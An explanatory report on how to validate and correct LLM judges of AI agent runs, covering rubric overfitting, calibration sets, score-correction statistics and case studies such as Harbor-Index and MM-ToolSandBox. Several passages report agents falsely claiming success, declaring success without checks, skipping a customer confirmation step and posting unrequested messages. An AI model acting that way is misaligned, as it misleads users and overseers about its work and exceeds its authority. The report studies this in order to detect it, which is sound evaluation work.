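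In one run, an agent started training a model in the background and ended its turn, expecting the system to wake it later, but the system shut down first. The status file read "success" because the process had exited cleanly. When the judge checked the run's other files, it found an empty training log and no predictions.

For each run, the judge wrote an analysis that tied every issue to evidence such as a line number or file name. A program rejected analyses that had too little detail or evidence. Another pass then matched each issue to one of the 45 patterns or to "none". While developing the taxonomy, the team added patterns for behaviour that was repeatedly matched to "none".

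The table compares this judge with the same model reading only the transcript in a single call. Precision is the share of a judge's labels that the experts also gave.

| | Full judge | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with experts, individual patterns | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity, individual patterns | 80.7% | 63.5% |
| Precision, individual patterns | 85.4% | 70.2% |
| Kappa with experts, four root causes | 0.83 | 0.62 |

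The full judge's agreement with the experts was fairly close to the experts' agreement with each other, though the judge still missed about one in five of the patterns they had labelled. The study attributes the improvement to the files. However, the full judge also had the structured rubric, so the comparison can't show how much the files contributed.

The rubric may also have pushed the judge towards finding fault. The checking program normally required at least 28 issues per analysis, and a rejected analysis had to be resubmitted with at least five more. Across the 800 runs, the judge recorded 12,712 instances of the patterns, or about 16 per run. The precision figure is reassuring, since experts agreed with most of the labels on the runs they had read.

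The rules also affect the findings. The rule that an agent gets no credit for admitting a flaw it leaves unrepaired defines the most common pattern, which the judge found in 82.5% of runs. A team that gave partial credit for admitting a flaw would report very different results for the same agents. Both rules are defensible, but readers need to know which one the rubric uses.

### Keeping test runs out of the rubric

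The AutoResearch team measured the judge's agreement on the same 50 runs that the experts had used to refine the taxonomy. The experts had already adjusted the definitions to handle the difficulties in those runs, so agreement on new ones could well be lower.

Suppose a judge grades 50 labelled runs and gets 40 right. The rubric's author reads the ten errors and adds an instruction for each. Three instructions state general rules, such as "an upgrade that the repair needs is not a side effect". The other seven only describe the run that prompted them, such as "upgrading the currency library is a side effect". With these instructions, the judge gets all 50 right.

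On 50 new runs, the old rubric would again have produced ten errors. The general rules prevent four of them. The narrow instructions prevent none and cause two new errors, including one where the judge fails an agent that needed the new currency library. The judge therefore gets 42 runs right, or 84%, while the rubric's author believes it is perfect. This is overfitting, because the rubric includes peculiarities of the examples as well as the standard they were meant to illustrate.

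Choosing between rubrics can have the same effect even if nobody writes a narrow instruction. Suppose an author tries 20 versions on the same 50 runs, and the judge would be right on 80% of new runs with any of them. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will get about 90% on average. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect, but an automatic optimiser may try far more than 20.

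The remedy is to divide the labelled runs into development runs and test runs before writing the rubric. The rubric's author can read the development runs as often as necessary, but sees the judge's results on the test runs only after the rubric is final. Dividing by task is safer than dividing by run, because ten attempts at the billing task will all mention the same library. If the author changes the rubric after reading errors on the test runs, those runs become development runs and the next test needs new ones.

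*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) follows this practice. The researchers labelled 540 model outputs to tune the judge's prompt and another 108, chosen in the same balanced way, to check it. They labelled the outputs without seeing the judge's initial scores or the models' names.

The worked example from Dubois and colleagues is less strict. Their judge for refusals matched 99.0% of the labels on 400 runs. The errors showed that some agents had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable, so the team added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and reran the judge on the same labelled set. The new definition is probably better, but the team would need to test it on runs outside that set to find out whether it made the judge more accurate.

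A proper split can still leave too few samples to test on. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave 20 of its 30 expert-labelled samples to an optimiser as examples for the judge and tested on the other ten. The judge's alignment with the expert scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Each score could be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the gain is roughly one fewer half-point disagreement on each dimension.

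### Who should write the rubric

If a model could write the rubric, experts would save time. Zhang and colleagues tested model-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Each judge picked an answer with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one written by people. These are the results for three of the seven judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
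|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics were better by 22 to 28 percentage points for all seven. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly barely helped. With only two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

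The models' rubrics often missed what the request left unsaid. One user asked about the savings on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher under it. A rubric like that would penalize an agent for honestly reporting that its task was impossible.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including some where the worse answer was longer or looked more polished. None of the pairs were agent runs. Their annotators also wrote the rubrics without seeing the answers, which suggests that experts can write much of a good rubric before criteria drift begins. Agent runs are likely to surprise experts more than single answers do.

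Models write better rubrics when they have some human work to start from. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of five automatic methods, the one that began with broad criteria chosen by people recovered the largest share of the human requirements, but that was only 53.8%. *RubricRAG* (2026) shows the model human rubrics for similar questions. This improved the model's rubrics, but they were still not as good as the human ones. *RubricHub* (2026) describes two other approaches, inferring criteria from preferences between pairs of answers and extracting them from documents that people have written, such as academic surveys.

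Human input can also make a rubric shorter. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system, on two tasks. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, and both wrongly failed good outputs at the same rate. For summaries of medical calls, both caught 33%, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, which may have helped it.

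Removing human labels altogether has worked less well. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges apply rubrics to three datasets of model-written text, then had a model rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. This increased agreement among the judges more than rewriting arbitrary clauses did, but it brought them no closer to the human annotators. Their agreement with the annotators was slightly lower than after the arbitrary rewrites on all three datasets, though the differences could be due to chance. Disagreement between judges can show which clauses are unclear, as CAISI found, but not what those clauses should mean.

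## Testing the judge against expert labels and correcting its scores

Once the rubric is final, the evaluator can measure how often the judge is wrong by comparing its labels with the experts' labels on a calibration set, a collection of trajectories that were not used to write the rubric. The judge's error rates on this set show whether it is good enough to use. The evaluator can also use them to correct the judge's scores on thousands of trajectories that nobody has read.

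### Drawing the calibration set

The simplest calibration set is a random sample of the runs the judge will score. Experts label every run in the sample, whether or not it was flagged, without seeing the judge's verdict.

Random samples contain few examples of anything rare. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Apple's benchmark for agents that work with images, a language model plays the user and a judge checks whether this simulated user behaved plausibly. An annotator found implausible behavior in only ten of 100 runs. The judge caught four of those ten, a sensitivity of 40%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%.

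Evaluators can get more examples of a failure by over-sampling the runs most likely to contain it, but they then have to correct for the over-sampling. The invented judge from earlier flags 15 of 1,000 runs for cheating, 10 of them correctly, and misses another 40 cheating runs. Experts label all 15 flagged runs and a random fifth of the other 985, or 197 runs. On average, they find eight cheating runs among the 197. Each of the 197 represents five unflagged runs, so the evaluator has to count it five times.

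| | Every labelled run counted once | Unflagged runs counted five times |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs that the judge flagged | 10 of 18 | 10 of 50 |
| Sensitivity | 56% | 20% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Share of runs with cheating | 8.5% | 5% |

Without the weights, the judge looks almost three times as sensitive as it is. But weights give a few runs a lot of influence. If the experts label only 50 of the unflagged runs, each one stands for about 20. The judge's estimated sensitivity is 20% if they find two cheating runs among the 50, and 34% if they find one. There is a 12% chance that they find none and conclude that the judge misses nothing. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in estimates of how often models write faulty code. Some estimates fell far below the true count, and others rose far above it because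 one rare failure turned up once. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by always mixing some ordinary samples in with the failure-prone ones.

Evaluators can also over-sample by adding known cheating runs from an archive. In principle, this changes agreement and kappa but not sensitivity or specificity. But it may inflate sensitivity, because an archive such as AISI's set of known cases contains only cheating that somebody noticed.

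### From 100 runs to an error rate

*MM-ToolSandBox* uses Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its main judge of whether the agent completed its task. The paper tests the judge against the majority verdict of three experts on 100 runs, 20 drawn at random from each of five agent set-ups. The experts passed 44 runs, while the judge passed 34, including two that the experts had failed.

If two of the judge's 34 passes were wrong, the other 32 were right. The experts passed 44 runs, so the judge wrongly failed 12 of them. The experts failed 56 runs, and the judge correctly failed all but two of these, or 54.

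| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Experts fail | 2 | 54 | 56 |

The judge and the experts agree on 86 runs. With a pass as the positive class, sensitivity is 32/44, or 0.73, and specificity is 54/56, or 0.96. The judge and the experts would agree on about 52% of runs by chance ($0.44 \times 0.34 + 0.56 \times 0.66$), so kappa is $(0.86 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52)$, or 0.71. The judge rarely passes a bad run, but it fails more than a quarter of the good ones.

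### Two ways to correct the score

The judge's pass rate is a mixture of good runs that it correctly passes and bad runs that it wrongly passes. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate and $p$ the judged one, then

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

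This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the 100 runs, it gives $0.304/0.692$, or 44%, which matches the experts' figure.

Prediction-powered inference is a simpler correction that subtracts the judge's average error. The judge wrongly passed 2 runs and wrongly failed 12, so its pass rate was 10 points too low. Subtracting this error of −10 points from 34% also gives 44%.

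Both methods must return 44% here because they are correcting the same runs that supplied the error rates. They can give different estimates for new runs. If the judge passes 50% of a new agent's runs, and no expert has read those runs, Rogan-Gladen gives $0.464/0.692$, or about 67%, while prediction-powered inference gives 60%.

The gap arises because prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is still 10 points, while Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge still fails 27% of good runs. Under the Rogan-Gladen assumption, the error grows as the agent produces more good runs. If 67% of the new agent's runs are good, the judge wrongly fails about 18 in every 100 runs and wrongly passes about one, so its score is 17 points too low.

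### Which assumption to trust

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new runs as for the calibration set. They won't be if the new agent's failures are harder to spot, for instance because it writes convincing reports of work it never did. Sometimes the corrected score shows that the rates have changed. If the judge fails 27% of good runs, even a perfect agent would score only 73%, so a judged score of 80% corrects to an impossible 111%. The correction also can't be calculated when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as they do for a judge that never flags anything, because it would require dividing by zero.

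Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the runs experts labelled as on the runs being scored. This assumption is safe when the experts labelled a random sample of the runs being scored, whatever pattern the judge's errors follow. It usually fails when the labelled runs come from other agents with a different success rate.

A refinement called PPI++ shows how the methods relate. It starts from the experts' pass rate and moves it by some multiple, $\lambda$, of the difference between the two judged rates:

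$$\theta = 0.44 + \lambda\,(0.50 - 0.34)$$

| $\lambda$ | Estimate for the new agent | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | Expert labels alone, ignoring the judge |
| 0.76 | 56% | PPI++, tuned for the smallest variance |
| 1 | 60% | Prediction-powered inference |
| 1.45 | 67% | Rogan-Gladen |

The value 0.76 applies when there are many more judged runs than labelled ones. The value 1.45 is 1/J, where J is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proves that if the judge's error rates carry over to a new model, PPI++ is unbiased for that model only with a value of 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

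Recent papers recommend different methods, largely because they make different assumptions about how the items were sampled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assume that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. They prove that prediction-powered inference then has a smaller variance in large samples than Rogan-Gladen, and that for yes/no labels tuned PPI++ is as precise as any method can be. With the 100 labels from *MM-ToolSandBox* and unlimited judged runs from the same five agents, the margin of error would be about 7 points for either form of prediction-powered inference and about 9 for Rogan-Gladen, compared with about 10 for the expert labels alone.

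Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because the share of good answers in calibration sets often differs from the share in the material being scored. In their simulations, Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased when the shares differed, while prediction-powered inference did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested its own method against Rogan-Gladen and found much the same trade-off. Its method needed fewer labels, but it was off by 14 points when 30% or 70% of the calibration items were good and 51% of the test items were. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. This result is fairly convincing because the paper was promoting its own method, not Rogan-Gladen.

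A third approach estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with limits on how bad the judge can be, and has a version for judges that are more accurate on some kinds of output than others. That version could suit agent runs, where a judge may do well on short runs and badly on long ones, but each kind of run needs its own labels.

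PPI++ is the better choice when experts have labeled a random sample of the agent's own runs. If a new agent has no labels, Rogan-Gladen at least allows for a change in the success rate, but the evaluator should label some of the agent's runs before relying on the result.

### How few labels leave the answer wide open

A corrected score is uncertain because the evaluator has judged a limited number of runs and because experts have labelled even fewer. The approximate variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate, as Lee and colleagues give it, is

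$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}\,(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}\,(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of judged runs, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good runs in the calibration set. They add small adjustments for small samples. The table applies their full formula to 1,000 runs of the new agent, half of which the judge passed. It assumes the same proportions as in the *MM-ToolSandBox* table for every number of labels.

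| Expert labels | 95% confidence interval for the new agent |
|---|---|
| 50 | 51% to 92% |
| 100 | 55% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 61% to 73% |

With 100 labels, judging a million runs instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only to 56–83%. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating sensitivity on 44 good runs. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot set and using it to decide how many good and bad runs to label next. For this judge, their rule would allocate about 70 of 100 labels to good runs. But nobody knows which runs are good until an expert has read them. The runs the judge passed are a reasonable place to look, provided the evaluator applies the weights described above.

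Prediction-powered inference gives a much narrower interval of 52% to 68% from the same 100 labels, but it assumes that the judge's average error is the same for the new agent. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same instead, the true rate is probably near the top of that interval or above it.

Reporting the raw score with an ordinary confidence interval is worse than either. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity 10,000 times. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

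An evaluator who can afford 100 expert labels might also skip the judge and report the experts' pass rate. Lee and colleagues worked out when a Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than that pass rate. Even in the most favourable case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. PPI++ is less vulnerable to a poor judge because it can reduce $\lambda$ towards zero and rely on the expert labels.

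### Sharing one calibration set between agents

Reusing a judge's error rates across agents can produce a false ranking, but evaluators will be tempted to do it because labelling a fresh set of runs for every agent is expensive. Suppose two agents both succeed on 60% of their runs, and the evaluator has calibrated the judge on the first. The second writes more persuasive reports, so the judge's specificity drops from 96% to 85% on its runs. The judge passes 45% of the first agent's runs and 50% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates gives 60% and 67%, which widens the gap even though the agents succeed equally often. The correction multiplies any such gap by 1 divided by Youden's J, which is 1.45 for this judge and 5 for a judge with a J of 0.2.

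Fiedler found an extreme case on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and a shared calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With a separate calibration set for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate sets correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points ahead excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

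The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, hardly better than guessing, which was a warning sign. But on the maths questions, where the two models were almost tied, the difference in J could have been due to chance, and the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval, and making weaker claims when these look bad. That makes sense for agents too, though it requires labelling some runs from every agent, which reduces the saving.

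*MM-ToolSandBox* contains some evidence that a judge's error rates depend on the agent it scores. A Qwen judge scored agents built on Qwen models 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher. The benchmark also allows a rough test of the corrections, because three judges scored the same Claude 4.5 Opus runs and the experts' 100 labels give error rates for all three.

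| Judge | Judged success rate | After Rogan-Gladen | After prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 53.5% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 58.5% | 54.0% | 51.5% |

The agent has one true success rate on these runs, so perfect corrections would make the judges' estimates equal. The Rogan-Gladen correction leaves the estimates about 11 points apart, slightly more than before, and reverses their order. Prediction-powered inference reduces the gap to about 7 points. Chance could account for the remaining differences, since 100 labels leave a margin of error of around 15 points on the first Rogan-Gladen figure. But someone who saw only the first row might report 65% with far too much confidence.

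The benchmark describes its published scores as lower bounds because Sonnet is a strict judge. That is right for strong agents, but false passes matter more when an agent rarely succeeds. At Sonnet's error rates, false passes and false failures cancel out when the true success rate is about 11.6%, which is also the judged score of the weakest agent, Qwen 3.5-4B. Correcting every score would therefore leave Qwen's unchanged and raise Opus's by almost 17 points. The calibration set contained no runs from Qwen 3.5-4B, so nobody knows whether Sonnet's error rates apply to it.

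### Harbor-Index: a judge that names the failure

It is harder for a judge to explain why an agent failed than to grade it pass or fail. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such an explanatory judge while converting more than 80 agent benchmarks to a common format. Harbor-Index is a selection of 82 difficult tasks from those benchmarks.

The failure modes came from models first and people second. Claude Opus 4.7 read a varied sample of failed runs and wrote one sentence about the root cause of each. Shi and colleagues grouped the sentences and merged near-duplicates by hand, ending with 18 candidate modes. Two separate panels of three annotators then labelled 182 other failed runs, deciding for each mode whether it was present and citing evidence. (The paper's main text instead describes two annotators and 200 runs.)

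The panels agreed at a kappa of 0.66 across all 18 failure modes. Shi and colleagues dropped the six modes with a kappa below 0.5. One panel had never used three of these six, including "premature termination" and "wrong output location". For the other 12 modes, a label counted if either panel had seen the failure.

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received all 12 definitions at once and could name up to three modes per run. Shi and colleagues reworded the definitions over 14 rounds to bring its answers closer to the panels' labels, and its final kappa was 0.51. Kappa was at least 0.5 on six of the 12 modes: wrong factual answers, bugs in the code, failing hidden tests after passing the supplied ones, delivering nothing, a broken environment and syntax errors.

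| Failure mode | Meaning | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified claim | The agent declares success without running an available check | The judge used the label about a tenth as often as it should have |
| False success claim | The agent relies on a check of its own that wrongly passes | Tightening the definition pushed cases into "unverified claim" |
| Wrong output schema | The content is largely right but the format is not | The judge missed cases with mismatched field names |
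| Agent timeout | The agent runs out of time or steps | Kappa was 0.48 with a short definition and zero with a longer one |
| Plan over implementation | The agent describes its next step and stops | It is easily confused with delivering nothing |
| Wrong target or layer | The agent makes a change where it can't have the required effect | The expert labels contained only two cases |

The first two rows matter most for judging whether agents report their work honestly. Shi and colleagues then applied the judge to about 6,000 failed runs and merged all six weak modes into "Others", which covers 17% to 24% of runs, depending on the agent. Merging them keeps readers from relying on bad labels, but also leaves no usable estimate of how often agents claimed success without checking.

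During the tuning, asking the judge a separate yes/no question about each mode worked less well than giving it the whole list. This result goes against Anthropic's suggestion to use a separate judge for each dimension. Shi and colleagues think the limited number of places on the list forced the judge to commit instead of answering "no" every time.

The judge's kappa of 0.51 and the panels' 0.66 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how the judge compares with people. The judge's kappa is probably too high, because it comes from the same 182 runs that guided the rewording. The panels' figure includes the six modes on which they agreed least, so they probably did better than 0.66 on the judge's 12 modes. The judge was also scored against the combined labels, which neither panel had produced alone.

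Combining labels this way catches more real failures but also keeps every false alarm. Suppose a failure occurs in 50 of 1,000 runs, and each panel independently finds 80% of the real cases and wrongly marks 2% of the other runs. Together the panels find 48 real cases but also mark about 38 runs without the failure. A perfect judge would match only 48 of these 86 labels, so its sensitivity would appear to be 56%. Annotators who have to cite evidence probably make fewer mistakes than this. Still, where panels disagree often, an evaluator should have someone settle the disputed labels before counting them as the judge's misses.

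### Is agreement between people a ceiling?

*MM-ToolSandBox* reports a kappa of 0.78 between individual experts and 0.71 between its judge and the majority of three experts. Because these are different comparisons, the first figure does not set an upper limit on the second. The paper nevertheless calls 0.78 a ceiling and describes the judge's score as close to it, on the grounds that no judge can be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

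A majority vote of experts is usually more accurate than the individual experts. The experts here agreed with each other on 89% of runs on average. If their errors were independent and equally likely on good and bad runs, each expert would be right about 94% of the time and the majority about 99%. A fourth expert of the same quality would then agree with the majority on 93.5% of runs, and a perfect judge would agree on 99%. The judge agreed with the majority on 86%, so it has more room to improve than the two kappas suggest. Experts often find the same runs difficult, so the room for improvement may be smaller than this calculation implies, but the experts' agreement with each other is still not a ceiling for the judge.

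*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, makes a fairer comparison. Six annotators labelled 90 responses in pairs. The judge agreed with individual annotators at a kappa of 0.71, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.76. Both figures compare single graders, so they support the claim that this judge agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier work on chatbot answers and finds that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges often match or exceed the agreement between annotators. In one of those studies, GPT-4 matched the human consensus more often than individual people did.

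Agreement between experts is more useful as a reference level than as a limit. If experts rarely agree, a judge that matches one of them perfectly may only be reproducing that person's habits. The judge or its instructions need work when experts agree well with each other but the judge doesn't agree with them. Where experts disagree because they want different rules, as with the three customers who never got their refunds, a higher kappa shows only whose rule the judge follows.

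### When the expert labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the expert label as correct, but experts make mistakes even when a question has a definite answer. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had two annotators decide whether pairs of entries referred to the same thing and checked their decisions against known answers. They were right about every matching pair but only 82.7% of the non-matching ones.

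A few wrong expert labels can change every figure, for example if the experts missed a fault in five of the 12 runs they had labeled good but the *MM-ToolSandBox* judge failed.

| | Original labels | After correcting five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' pass rate | 44% | 39% |
| Agreement | 86% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 73% | 82% |
| Specificity | 96% | 97% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| New agent, Rogan-Gladen | 67% | 59% |
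| New agent, prediction-powered inference | 60% | 55% |

Changing five labels lowers the Rogan-Gladen estimate for the new agent by 8 points. The confidence intervals above account for the small number of labels but not for errors in them. Mistakes that experts and judges share are harder to notice. If both accept a false report of success, the run counts as agreement, the judge looks more accurate than it is, and neither correction removes the error.

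Rereading only the runs on which the judge and the experts disagree can only raise the judge's measured agreement, because any label that changes will change in its favour, while shared mistakes stay hidden. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, reviewed disagreements by showing annotators the judge's label and reasons and asking whether the label was acceptable. It used the answers to identify ambiguous cases and warns against treating them as an independent measure of agreement. A fairer check of the *MM-ToolSandBox* labels would mix the 14 disputed runs with a random selection of the other 86 and give them all to a new expert, without saying which were disputed or what the judge had decided.

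## What experts and automated judges each catch

An automated judge's error rate shows how often it is wrong but not why, and the fix depends on the cause. For example, a better rubric won't help a judge that accepts whatever the agent claims, nor will a better model help if the judge isn't given a log file it needs. Several recent studies compare judges with experts, or with another trusted record, in enough detail to show what went wrong.

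### The rubric has no place for the failure

*Catching One in Five* (June 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu and fills a cart, and it should place the order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. The researchers generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each. A built-in judge passed or failed each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, gave its reasons, and could add a note about a suspected bug. Human reviewers read the conversations and tool calls in full and recorded each recurring problem as a pattern.

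In one batch, the reviewers found nine patterns, and the judging system had captured two of them (22%). With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects. The release gate, an automatic pass-or-fail check that can block the agent, passed all 100 and caught none of the defects.

The reviewers eventually confirmed 30 patterns across all batches. Half of them had no category in the judge's rubric.

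| Kind of problem | Patterns | Category in the judge's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the cart, quantities or what the customer is referring to | 8 | None |
| Wrong facts or misused tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Tone and language | 7 | Brand voice |
| Ignoring safeguards such as the confirmation step | 3 | None |
| Failing to recover, for example after a customer withdraws a complaint | 2 | None |
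| Safety, such as allergies | 2 | None |

The judge often noticed these problems anyway. It wrote a bug note on 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described a fault in the cart or the confirmation step. It scored 113 of those 114 under brand voice, the only category broad enough to include them. In one conversation, which it also scored under brand voice, a customer realises they are allergic to dairy but still tells the agent to confirm the order. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before confirming it.

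None of these notes could have blocked a release, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. The gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a fixed programmed rule. In an earlier set, it failed 121 of 381 conversations, each time because the agent had not responded. The result of 0 out of 23 is therefore largely due to how the gate was set up. The company could fix this without a better model by adding the missing categories and having the gate fail conversations on them.

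It is unclear how well the repaired gate would work, because the researchers sorted the notes by keyword and do not report how many were correct or whether any described the 23 defects. If every note counted as a failure, the gate would block 57% of conversations. Some of the missed defects also seem to be ones the judge cannot detect. For example, when a customer says "just confirm my order" after two questions about caffeine, a grader has to remember which order the agent proposed three messages earlier. The researchers rate the judge's detection of such faults as close to zero, though they give only rough grades.

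The study covers one ordering agent, and all three authors work for the company Lumivate. They deliberately over-sampled the long, complicated conversations in which the gate does worst, and the 23 defects come from one analyst's reading. The percentages probably don't apply to other systems. The wiring fault could easily occur elsewhere, and a team can check for it in an afternoon by giving the gate a conversation to which the judge has given the worst possible score.

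### The run looks like a success

Some judges are asked the right question and still answer it wrongly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines "false success", where an agent reports that it has finished the task but the database shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a \$686 refund is on its way when no refund exists. Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench, of which 1,730 had failed. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failures (36%). The share was 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, and over 45% in the airline and retail tasks.

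Five judges then rated how likely each run in a sample of about 300 was to have failed. Advani measured them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}})$$

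Suppose a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true successes 0.5 and 0.2. The false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a false and a true success, so the judge's AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off score and doesn't depend on how rare failures are.

| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | Given the task's full requirements |
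|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | Not tested |

No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, and several were no better than guessing. Advani attributes this to judges treating confident closing language as evidence that the agent finished. Among agents that had failed, the judges consistently gave lower failure scores to those that claimed success than to those that admitted failure.

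That can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message helped the best judge only a little. When Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving just the customer's requests and the tool outputs, the best score was 0.61. Some of the reference labels may also be wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited τ²-Bench retail runs and found that the benchmark had failed eight good runs out of 112. At that rate, nearly 290 of Advani's 895 failed retail runs would be successes, and a judge that correctly passed them would lose marks.

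A simple classifier that looks for telltale words and phrases did much better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that if each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This second comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the runs in its test but only about 7% in the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them, even if every flag is right.

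The classifier also had an advantage over the judges because it had learned from labelled examples of the same kind of conversation. When it trained on airline runs and graded retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not much above the best judge's. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain to recover most of the loss.

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps, and the judges' best AUROC was 0.54. This score is weak evidence of whether they can detect failure, because every run in that sample had failed. A perfect judge would have marked them all as failures and scored 0.5.

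All five judges are old by now, and *AgentHorizon* tests newer ones. People wrote pairs of similar instructions for desktop tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Pairing a recording with the other instruction produces a run that is competent throughout but does the wrong task. In one case, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, and the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it exactly as requested. When Qwen 3.6 27B saw the recordings without any instruction, it called 98.9% of them successful, whether or not they matched the instruction they had been paired with.

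The best judge, GPT-5.5 with file and search tools, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the harder part of the test, which consists of runs that three weaker models often misjudged. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on good runs and on bad ones, here 72% and 90%. On the rest of the test, GPT-5.5 reached 92.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run that had posted an unrequested update to a company's all-staff channel. It also rejected a good run because it judged a folder to be in the wrong place.

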